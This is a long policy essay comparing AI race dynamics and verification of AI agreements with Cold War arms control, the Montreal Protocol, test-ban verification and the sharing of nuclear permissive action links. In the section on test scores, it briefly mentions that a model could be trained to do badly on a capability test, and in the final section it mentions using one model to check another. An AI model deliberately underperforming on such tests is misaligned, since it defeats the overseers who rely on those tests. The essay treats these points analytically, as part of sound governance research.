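If much of AI risk calls for mutual restraint, the closest Cold War precedents are the agreements on missiles. At the Moscow summit of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two defensive sites of 100 interceptors each. Two years later they cut this to one site. Defences were attractive in themselves, as Kosygin's angry reply to McNamara in 1967 showed. But each side could answer the other's interceptors with more missiles, so both could expect to spend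 a great deal for little lasting protection, which means that A in the example was small.

The two countries accepted limits on weapons they valued. At the same summit they signed SALT I, which froze the number of their missile launchers for five years. SALT II, in 1979, set equal ceilings, and although the US Senate never approved it, both governments largely kept to its limits until 1986.

The two countries were roughly equal by then, which probably helped. A freeze would have been unattractive to Moscow while it was far behind, and Washington would have had less reason to offer one. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,600 land-based long-range missiles and the United States had about 1,050, but the United States had more bombers and more warheads.

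SALT I set no limit on a technology in which the United States was clearly ahead, missiles carrying several warheads aimed at separate targets. The United States had begun deploying them in 1970, and the Soviet Union had not yet tested such a system. Washington found the lead too tempting to trade away, but within a few years the Soviet Union had multiple warheads too, on larger missiles, and American strategists were worrying about them.

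Parity was not always necessary. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, although the United States had several times as many warheads. In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, which then expanded its own programme. That is the worst outcome in the example for the side that holds back, but it harmed the United States less than the example suggests because the country still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Rough equality seems to have mattered most for limits on the weapons that decided the balance of power. Two rounds of SALT are weak evidence even for that, because spy satellites were improving over the same years and may also have made the agreements possible.

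Countries would also give up more by holding back on AI than they did by holding back on missiles. Goldstein and Salib point out that a country can put the money it saves on weapons into housing or health care, but a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up new medicines, faster science and wealth. If every country that races in the example also gains 10 in civilian benefits, whatever its rival does, the risk from racing alone must exceed 20%, rather than 10%, before a country does better by holding back when its rival holds back.

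### What a lead of some months implies

In April 2025 Brundage and Werner wrote that Chinese developers tended to match the best American models some months later, and that the gap had narrowed. They thought that American export controls on chips were slowing China down but would only delay its getting very powerful AI. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind the American frontier. By the standards of the missile age, a gap of months is close to parity. China could accept a freeze without being left far behind, and the United States cannot count on keeping its lead for long.

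But being nearly level may make a race more likely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Each state is most tempted to race when the two are almost level, because cutting corners might be enough to win. In the missile balance of 1972, by contrast, a few more missiles would not have given either side a decisive victory. So whether parity helps depends on whether the first country to reach some level of AI gains a lasting advantage or only a temporary one. In the model, a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller.

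A wide gap can also cause trouble. Roussel and colleagues describe a case where the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. In the example, the condition p1·L > A has to hold for each country separately. With p1 at 15%, a leader that would gain only 5 more by racing alone holds back, while a laggard that would gain 20 more races.

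The leader can also use its lead for safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leading firm stops at a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. But a six-month lead allows at most six months of waiting, and the SALT I negotiations took two and a half years.

### Whether the leader should keep racing

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was a scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. It noted that shortly after the call, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment.

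Someone can make this argument without thinking AI is safe. If China is going to race anyway, the United States does better by racing whenever (p2 − p1)·L < A, in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. A country with a comfortable lead may also be able to act more cautiously than one struggling to catch up.

Critics of racing reply that this treats China's choice as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* argues that when one country races, the other becomes more likely to, and that the gains from winning may be smaller than they look. Goldstein and Salib add that a country falling behind may attack before its rival becomes unbeatable, a danger the example leaves out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that such attacks happened often in role-playing games about the AI race, sometimes after very strong safety efforts. These games are weak evidence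 of how governments would behave, but if the danger is real, it strengthens the case against racing.

Goldstein and Salib would like to remove the advantage of leading in AI. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so if the leader shared its best model, nobody would be ahead. Since either country might share an inferior model and keep a better one secret, they propose that the two governments fund a joint laboratory and make it the best in the world. This would avoid losing the civilian benefits of AI by holding back its development, but it would require far more cooperation than SALT, which never required the superpowers to merge their missile laboratories.

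Some industry leaders have moved towards restraint. In 2025 Brundage and Werner cited Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as an advocate of a world in which only the United States has very advanced AI. Fudenberg and Koh report that by September 2026 he was calling for slower development of frontier models so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several other American AI companies soon voiced support.

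The two camps may disagree less than they seem to, since the American Enterprise Institute was attacking a pause by one country and many critics of racing want a pause by both. With risks of 15% and 20%, both could be right, because each country gets 0 if both pause and −20 if both race, but a country that pauses alone gets −25.

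## Does AI contain anything an agreement could single out, count and check?

If the United States and China agreed to pause AI development together, each would need to know what the other had promised to stop and whether it had stopped. This was easier in several earlier agreements on shared dangers because each dealt with a specific physical thing. Laboratories could isolate the smallpox virus, monitoring stations could measure sulphur dioxide crossing a border, and refrigerator makers could keep selling refrigerators after replacing the gas that damaged the ozone layer. A limit on AI development also needs something specific to identify and check, although the hotline between Washington and Moscow did not.

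The separability argument is that AI contains nothing an agreement could single out, because a model's dangerous and useful abilities come from the same weights. Engineers know of no set of weights they could delete to remove a model's ability to attack a power company while leaving everything else intact. The coding skill that lets a model find a flaw also lets it repair one. Developers can leave some dangerous material out of the training data, but this probably works better for specialised facts, such as how to grow a pathogen, than for a general skill like programming. They can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. If the argument is right, the two countries can only limit AI as a whole, or some ingredient or use of it.

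### How the Montreal Protocol worked

The ozone layer shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans, and related gases called halons in fire extinguishers. By the 1980s, scientists had good evidence that both could destroy ozone. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The United States ratified it in April 1988, and the Soviet Union accepted it that November.

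The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) lists five CFCs and three halons and gives each a weight for how much ozone it destroys. For example, a country that consumed 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 (weight 1.0) and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 (weight 0.8) in 1986, the baseline year, had a baseline of 1,400 weighted tonnes. It had to stay within 1,400 from July 1989, 1,120 (80%) from July 1993 and 700 (50%) from July 1998, but it could choose which CFCs to cut. The treaty capped halons separately, at their 1986 level.

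The Montreal Protocol defined a country's consumption of the listed gases as production plus imports minus exports. Governments reported their own figures every year, so nobody had to measure leaks from individual refrigerators. The 1987 text provided for no inspections and left members to decide at a later meeting how to treat countries that broke the rules. It did penalize countries that stayed out, because members had to stop importing the listed gases from them within a year of the treaty taking effect. This light checking was probably enough because neither superpower saw the other's refrigerators as a threat.

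Members also promised to help develop and spread substitutes, which chemical companies were already working on. They could tighten the cuts without negotiating a new treaty. If they failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of total consumption could bind all members, normally within six months.

### Which steps carry over to AI

An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's baseline and schedule if it had something to list as controlled. The protocol's ratings of how much each substance depletes ozone would be harder to copy, because a tonne of CFC-11 does about the same damage whoever releases it, whereas the same amount of computing can be used to train a dangerous model or forecast the weather.

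AI has no good counterpart to the substitutes for CFCs. People bought CFCs to keep food cold, and other gases could do that. People buy frontier models for their abilities, which are what the agreement would limit. Specialised models could replace general ones for some work, but a model that helps a company with programming uses the same skill to find software flaws.

The rule for tightening the cuts would be very useful in an AI agreement, because AI changes much faster than refrigeration. But two countries cannot outvote each other, so the United States and China would both have to agree to every revision.

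### Training compute

The most common candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and an operator can calculate the total from the number of chips, their speed and the running time. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Four of them cap training compute, at levels ranging from 10²⁴ operations to a thousand times that, 10²⁷. The proposal with the lowest cap also limits further training of a finished model to 10²³ operations, because a developer could otherwise train a model within the first limit and improve it later.

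The developer and the owner of the data centre know how much compute a training run used, but outsiders would depend on their records. A cheat could split a run between sites or use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one and usually takes less compute.

For a limit on training compute, ordinary technical progress is a bigger problem than cheating. According to the *capabilities index* kept by Epoch AI, an American research group, developers need only about a sixth of the previous year's training compute to reach the same capability, because their software improves. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a much higher rate, although the discussion there gives several reasons to think it too high. Even at the lower rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would fall below a ceiling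 of 10²⁴ in less than two years.

Running a model is getting cheaper too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

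Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the annual fall at five- to tenfold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that posted prices, adjusted for quality, fell by only about half each year, and that the price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models process more text per task. But Zhu tracks market prices, while Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, as someone trying to evade a limit would. A better reason for caution is that the 13-fold figure rests on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, as Roodman (2026) explains in *The plunging price of thought*. Nobody knows whether the cost of more dangerous abilities is falling at the same rate.

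### Chips and data centres

Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so they are the closest thing in AI to tonnes of CFCs. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory those chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow each new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

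Chips that already exist are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. Data centre size is usually measured in Nvidia H100 chips, and a site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts. In one study, an automatic classifier of satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed every one below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

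Because the compute needed to train a given ability falls sixfold each year, a violation would soon shrink to these sizes. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100. The table shows how long the training would take.

| | Operations needed | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
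| Today | 10²⁵ | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 5 days | 48 days | 16 months |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10²³ | 19 hours | 8 days | 80 days |
| After three years | 4.6 × 10²² | 3 hours | 32 hours | 13 days |

Today, anyone cheating on a fixed limit would need either a site that satellites can find or most of a year. Two years from now, they could do it with a shipping container in eleven weeks. This trend may slow, but it would have to slow a great deal for the limit to stay enforceable as long as the arms treaties of the 1970s lasted.

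Governments can also hide larger sites on purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Smuggling makes the count even less reliable. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips.

Outsiders can still estimate how large some data centres are. One study in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Large sites like these matter most while the most capable models need them.

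### Test scores, uses and published weights

An agreement could limit what models can do instead of limiting their ingredients. For instance, it could ban the release of any model that scores above an agreed level on a test of how much it helps a novice make a pathogen. Such a limit would target the danger most directly. But only someone with access to the model can run the test, and a developer could hand over a weaker version or train the model to do badly on it. The test is also sensitive. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that working together on tests for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers could leak national security information.

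Benchmark scores can mislead even when no one has manipulated them. When Zhu removed benchmarks that showed signs of contamination (models may have seen the questions in training), the ranking of the models hardly changed. But the estimated rate of price decline changed by 0.49 log points a year, a large change relative to the main estimate of 0.73. Tests may therefore be good for ranking models but leave unclear how capable each one is, which must be known to apply a threshold.

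A ban on particular uses avoids the problem of separating abilities because it does not restrict the model itself. The United States and China have both said that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Checking this promise would mean counting the tasks each country gives to AI in its nuclear command. Neither country will show these to the other, and a software update could change them overnight. Compliance would depend mostly on each government's own fear of an accident.

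The publication of a model's weights is easy to detect because anyone can download and test the model. An agreement could require certain tests or a delay before release. But a developer could evade this rule by leaking the weights and claiming they were stolen. The rule would also soon become outdated, because the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. To keep an ability out of private hands for longer than that, a rule would have to cover small models too.

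### Measuring each other's bombs

Even when the two sides can count something, they have to trust the measurement. In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. Each side planned to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs these waves, so an explosion there looks smaller from far away than the same explosion elsewhere. When American analysts applied a formula based on Nevada tests to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska, they got 300 kilotons.

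They corrected too little for this at the Soviet sites, and in the 1980s Washington repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) argue in *The Politics of Verification* that the Soviet readings were within the scatter expected if no test had exceeded the limit.

The Reagan administration wanted to use another method, called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the rate at which it shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. CORRTEX required working at the rival's test site, so the two countries agreed to try it out. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes a plan for one explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, with both sides measuring each on site. The explosions took place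 in August and September 1988. For the second, the US Air Force loaded 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment bound for the Soviet Union, according to the centre's *JVE at Nevada Test Site*.

In Nevada, CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. Data from Soviet seismic stations, which Washington had dismissed as unreliable, gave an estimate of 140. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the American device had registered a "violation" by the United States. American officials answered that the test was within the limit, and they may well have been right, since CORRTEX had a margin of error of about 30%. After the second explosion, the White House said that the method had been shown to work and that Moscow should accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The US Senate approved the treaty in 1990, sixteen years after Nixon signed it.

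In the experiment, each government planned the size of an explosion and then watched the other's instruments measure it. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought that meeting American physicists had mattered more than the measuring procedures. But van der Vink and Paine argue that measurement was never the main obstacle. They say American officials who opposed a complete test ban exaggerated the weaknesses of seismology to delay one. In 1987 the White House complained that seismologists had no data from the Soviet Union, yet it rejected a proposal for twelve seismic stations there that Moscow seemed willing to accept.

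In an AI version of the experiment, each country could train a model of known size while the other used its own instruments to estimate how much compute the training used. If van der Vink and Paine are right, this would help two governments that wanted a limit, but a government that did not want one could keep arguing about the margin of error.

### Instruments for AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses large numbers of AI chips. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two rely on devices attached from outside: network taps that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies.

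Inspectors could use the sensors to check an operator's records of its computing. The operator would declare every job its chips had run, and inspectors would rerun a sample of those jobs on computers that both sides trust. They would then compare the declared total with an estimate from the sensor readings. If the readings indicated 100 units of computing and the declared jobs accounted for only 80, the operator would have to explain the other 20.

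Inspectors could check a training run in a similar way. In the method that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls proof of learning, the developer regularly saves the weights during training and records which data it used. An inspector starts from one saved copy, repeats the next stretch of training and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. The paper also describes a sealed enclosure in which a second processor records the AI chip's work. If someone breaks in, it wipes its secret keys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds ways to check where chips are and whether a reported test score is authentic.

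Most of this equipment is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could bypass the chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but a violation involving only a few loyal people might produce no whistleblower. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record all the traffic of a group of AI chips in a way both sides could trust. The gateway is still a schematic design, and others would have to decide which jobs break the rules.

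Baker and colleagues also limit their scheme to the use of thousands of chips for several months. As training becomes more efficient, more dangerous models may need less than that. One answer is to restrict research into more efficient training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors review training at monitored sites for forbidden new methods. This would keep the methods out of the largest data centres, though small secret sites could still use them.

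Inspections also carry risks. Bucknall and colleagues rate verification as one of the less risky subjects for rivals to research together, but point out that inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and weak points, and that a country could hide a flaw in a jointly built instrument and use it to fake compliance. They suggest building the instruments in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, a sensible precaution for any instrument that both governments have to trust. Baker and colleagues also worry that a government could abuse a system that lets it see and control all large-scale computing.

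Koopmanschap and Barten assume that someone carries out the checks properly. They don't address how the US and China would check each other, which may be the hardest part. The talks on anti-satellite weapons failed partly because inspections would have exposed too many secrets, and a frontier data centre may hold at least as many.

### The precedent of nuclear material

A technology with both good and bad uses can still be controlled, so the separability argument is too strong if it implies otherwise. Uranium fuels both power stations and bombs, and the centrifuges that enrich it to less than 5% for a typical reactor can also enrich it to about 90% for a weapon. Even so, the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps accounts of civilian nuclear material in most of the world. It counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Operators measure and declare what they have, and inspectors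 check the figures, seal containers and install cameras. These safeguards work by tracking the material, so they don't require removing the property that makes it dangerous.

Separability is therefore a matter of degree, and chips have some of the features that make nuclear material controllable. They are hard to make, few companies make them, and training a frontier model takes a great many of them. Both chips and nuclear material are also hard to control at undeclared sites. Inspectors were checking Iraq's declared nuclear material in the 1980s, but they discovered the scale of its secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Koopmanschap and Barten find that undeclared sites are the hardest part of controlling chips.

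The computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls sixfold every year, while the plutonium needed for a bomb does not. Plutonium also stays in the bomb, but a trained model can be moved off the chips that trained it, so inspectors could account for every chip in a country and still miss a copy of the weights on a disk.

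## How did Washington share nuclear safety devices with Moscow, and why not with Beijing?

Rivals who cannot agree to limit a dangerous technology can still help each other keep it under control. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about a lock that prevents people from setting off a nuclear weapon without orders. This is the closest Cold War parallel to cooperation on AI safety, because both sides prized the dangerous technology, yet one helped the other control it. But in the 1990s Washington would not give China similar help, although the United States was on much better terms with China than it had been with the Soviet Union in 1962.

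### What the lock does

Engineers call the lock a permissive action link (PAL). It was originally meant to keep America's allies from firing American weapons in Europe. Around 1960, by one account, American inspectors at a West German airfield found a plane loaded with nuclear weapons and ready to take off, with a German pilot in the cockpit. The only safeguard was an 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine. He said he would shoot the pilot if the plane left without orders, but Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

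The Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records that by June 1962 the White House had a crash programme to fit PALs to the weapons in Europe. The first PALs were basic coded switches. Some were combination locks that blocked access to the arming controls. Others kept an electrical circuit open until the crew plugged in a portable device and entered a four-digit code. Trying all 10,000 possible codes at ten seconds each would take about 28 hours, but a skilled thief might instead run a wire around the switch.

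Later PALs made both methods much harder. They take codes of six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong ones. With ten tries at a six-digit code, a thief would have one chance in 100,000 of guessing it. Designers also moved the PAL deep inside the weapon and surrounded it, or the whole weapon, with a skin that ruins the weapon if anyone cuts through it. An engineer designing such a system has to know how the weapon fires, which parts a thief could reach and what to destroy first.

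### Four cases

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses archival documents and 20 interviews to compare four cases and find out why the United States shared devices like these with some countries and not others.

The first case is the Soviet Union in 1961–63. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, gave a public speech on American precautions against accidental and unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. American scientists then discussed PALs with Soviet colleagues at a 1963 meeting of Pugwash, an international network of scientists worried about nuclear war. The idea had reached Moscow within about six months of the crash programme in Europe. It is hard to tell how much this changed Soviet practice, since Soviet engineers may have been working on their own locks.

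American weapons specialists made nine visits to China between 1990 and 1999. Their hosts repeatedly asked for help with nuclear safety devices but never got it.

Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that militants might get hold of a Pakistani weapon. Washington gave Pakistan about $100 million of basic aid, such as fencing, detectors and training, but no complex devices.

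The United States did share complex technology with Russia. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together to protect warheads under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, an agreement signed in December 1994. Ding follows this case until 2007.

| Case | Kind of help at issue | Trust between the scientists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple coded switch | Little, and little needed | Shared as an idea |
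| China, 1990–99 | Complex devices | Growing, then broken | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Basic security and complex devices | Little | Basic aid given, complex devices withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex devices | Strong | Shared through joint work |

Ding argues that one country can share a simple safety device with another by describing the concept, but that this doesn't work for complex devices. Once a Soviet engineer had heard that the Americans put a coded switch in the firing circuit, he could design his own. A tamper-proof PAL also requires tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down and have to learn by working together. This would include, for instance, knowing which protective skins fail in the cold and which tests catch the failure.

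This kind of joint work is risky because a complex PAL reveals a good deal about the weapon it protects. American engineers who explained how to build one deep inside a warhead would also be describing how their own warheads fire, and perhaps how to defeat the locks on them. The engineers receiving help would have to describe their warheads too. Each side needs to trust that the other will not use safety as a cover for spying, and needs enough experience of the other to know which questions not to ask.

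### What happened to the Chinese requests

Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, gives the fullest account of the American side in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). According to Hecker, the first Chinese request came in the early 1980s, well before Ding's case begins. Agnew, by then retired as director of Los Alamos, was the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts asked for help with PALs, and he took the request back to Washington. Department of Energy officials said that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help, a position Agnew thought very short-sighted.

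In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China kept its weapons safe mainly through careful handling, because the designs were not very safe. In many American warheads, a stray spark or bullet that sets off the conventional explosive at one point will not cause a significant nuclear explosion. Chinese warheads apparently lacked this property. That October Hecker visited Mianyang, the centre of the Chinese weapons programme, and found his hosts particularly interested in working on weapon safety. He recommended it to Washington as one of four areas for a joint programme.

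The State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials. Officials from six agencies supervised it. According to Hecker, most of Washington worried about Chinese spying and about China's links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Joint projects began only in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating how to guard and account for nuclear material. The Americans at Los Alamos hoped that such work would eventually build enough trust to discuss the weapons themselves.

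In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. The committee then examined the weapons laboratories as well, because an informant had given the CIA evidence in 1995 that China had details of the W88, an advanced American warhead. The Cox Report, completed in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons and could use it in its next missiles.

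Hecker is not a neutral witness, since he had run the laboratory at the centre of the scandal. But other reviewers also found fault with the report. Scholars at Stanford wrote that some of its important facts were wrong. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage and that this had probably sped up its programme. But the panel thought China had more likely used the secrets to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. It also asked the government to consider what contacts between the laboratories might contribute to safety before cutting them off. Congress paid no attention, and cooperation between the weapons laboratories stopped.

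The attempt to restart the cooperation failed over the wording of a letter. In 2004 the Chinese scientist Hu Side told Hecker that he wanted to resume, but General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, first wanted a letter from Washington stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the American official in charge, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial", and Qian insisted on both. The Cox Report had persuaded much of the Chinese public, including some of the bomb designers' own families, that these celebrated scientists had copied their designs.

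### Other explanations

Hostility between the governments cannot explain the four cases, because Washington told Moscow about PALs just after the two had come close to war. American domestic politics explains more. American and Chinese weapons scientists had been meeting since about 1979. By Hecker's account, they got on well, but officials kept them from discussing weapon safety years before the Cox Report. Hecker first visited his Russian counterparts in 1992, and an agreement on warhead safety followed within three years. If trust between scientists were all that mattered, an agreement with China should have come first.

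This suggests that patient contact between laboratories will not be enough if politicians object. It does not refute Ding, because politics and trust affect each other. Officials decide how long scientists may work together and on what, so a cautious government can prevent them from building the trust that would have made it less cautious.

Legal limits seem a weak explanation for why Washington did not share the devices with China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control of them, to anyone, or to help countries without that status acquire them. But the treaty counts China, which tested a bomb in 1964, as a nuclear-weapon state, and the locks are not themselves weapons. Nor did the treaty prevent the exchange with Russia. It was a more serious obstacle to sharing with Pakistan, which the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon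 state. American secrecy law also limited what scientists could tell any foreigner.

Washington may also have felt little urgency because China had few warheads and usually kept them apart from its missiles, which made an unauthorised launch less of a worry than it had been with Soviet forces. That does not explain why Washington turned down a government that kept asking, especially when Hecker's team believed China's warheads were vulnerable to accidents and terrorists.

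Pakistan is the best evidence for Ding's view, because the two governments shared simple safety measures but not complex ones in the same years, so the general state of their relations cannot explain the difference. The comparison between China and Russia is less clear. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45, so Americans could expect to learn from the Russians but would mostly be teaching the Chinese. Russia was also in chaos after the Soviet collapse, and the danger of stolen warheads seemed immediate. Four cases are too few to show how much the outcome depended on complexity, parity in nuclear experience, or fear of theft.

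The Soviet case is also weaker evidence than it seems. By the 1990s the idea of a coded switch had been public for thirty years, and China did not need American permission to use it. The simple kind of sharing may therefore be easy partly because it requires so little from the side that shares.

### Suspicion on the receiving side

Pakistani officials feared that American safety devices would contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons. A country that receives only the idea and builds its own device avoids this problem, which is another reason simple methods are easier to share.

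China had reason to fear espionage. When Agnew toured Lop Nur, he took rock samples home for Los Alamos to analyse. Three of the five Americans who went there in June 1990 worked in or with foreign intelligence analysis, and Hecker says the Chinese knew this. Yanliang Pan reports in the *Foreign Service Journal* that what the visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. The Chinese accepted this because they were learning too. Hecker thinks they cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories trained people, ran experiments and checked computer codes. Much of this tacit knowledge is as useful for building weapons as for making them safe.

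Washington's refusal to help may not have kept PALs from China. By 1994, Hecker's team suspected that Russia had already given China some help with them, and Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories have worked together since the early 1990s. If the team was right, Washington lost insight into the Chinese programme without denying China the technology.

### Cooperation since the Cox Report

The two countries continued to work together on civilian nuclear security. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Security between the United States and China* (Pregenzer, 2011) describes work to protect nuclear and radioactive material under an agreement on peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive sources. In January 2011, Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao agreed to jointly build a training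 centre 35 kilometres from Tiananmen Square. It opened on 18 March 2016 and teaches guards and technicians from across the region how to detect intruders and stop smugglers. Zhang (2016), a nuclear specialist at Harvard, called the progress remarkable "in every area except the one that arguably matters most", the military sector.

Official cooperation then shrank. In 2018 the United States heavily restricted civil nuclear exports to China because it feared theft and military use of the technology. Pan notes that the restrictions ended a plan by TerraPower, Bill Gates's reactor company, to build its first reactor in China.

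Unofficial contacts lasted longer. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) covers Stanford's work with Chinese agencies from 2014 to 2020. Many of the Chinese participants came from the institute that does the theoretical work on China's warheads, so Stanford reached people whom the American weapons laboratories no longer could. The two sides mostly studied nuclear terrorism and North Korea.

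On 28 and 29 July 2026, experts from both countries met at the centre near Beijing for a Track II dialogue, a regular policy discussion between non-officials from rival states. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that helped organise the meeting, says in its own report of the talks that strategic competition has "derailed official engagement" on nuclear security (NTI, 2026). According to Thorpe (2026), a fellow there, participants agreed that humans must stay involved at every stage when nuclear facilities use AI. They also wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency to have the money and authority to govern such uses. None of this binds either government, but it is the sort of simple rule that rivals should be able to share if Ding's explanation is right.

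### A permissive action link for AI

Jason Matheny, the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". He served on the US National Security Commission on AI, which wanted a working group on AI with American allies, according to CSET's *AI War Games and the Challenge of China*. Permissive Action Links (PALs) also began among allies.

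A PAL for AI could be as simple as requiring two people to each enter a code before an AI system can do something drastic, such as shut down part of a power grid. A much more ambitious version would encrypt a model's weights so that they run only on chips that hold the right key and erase it if anyone tampers with the chips.

The first version is like a seatbelt, which a competent engineer can copy after seeing one and which works in almost any car. The second is like automatic braking, whose sensors, software and brakes must suit one another and the particular car. Teaching a rival to build the chip lock would mean explaining how the chip works and how someone might break it. Supplying finished chips would raise the same worry about hidden switches that Pakistan had. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chip maker Nvidia to answer allegations of backdoors in its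 H20 chips, which Nvidia denied.

Other AI safety methods that resemble seatbelts include keeping a person in charge of nuclear launch decisions, releasing a model to a few users first, and using one model to check another's actions. An American developer could describe any of these in a short paper, and a Chinese developer could build its own version without asking for help.

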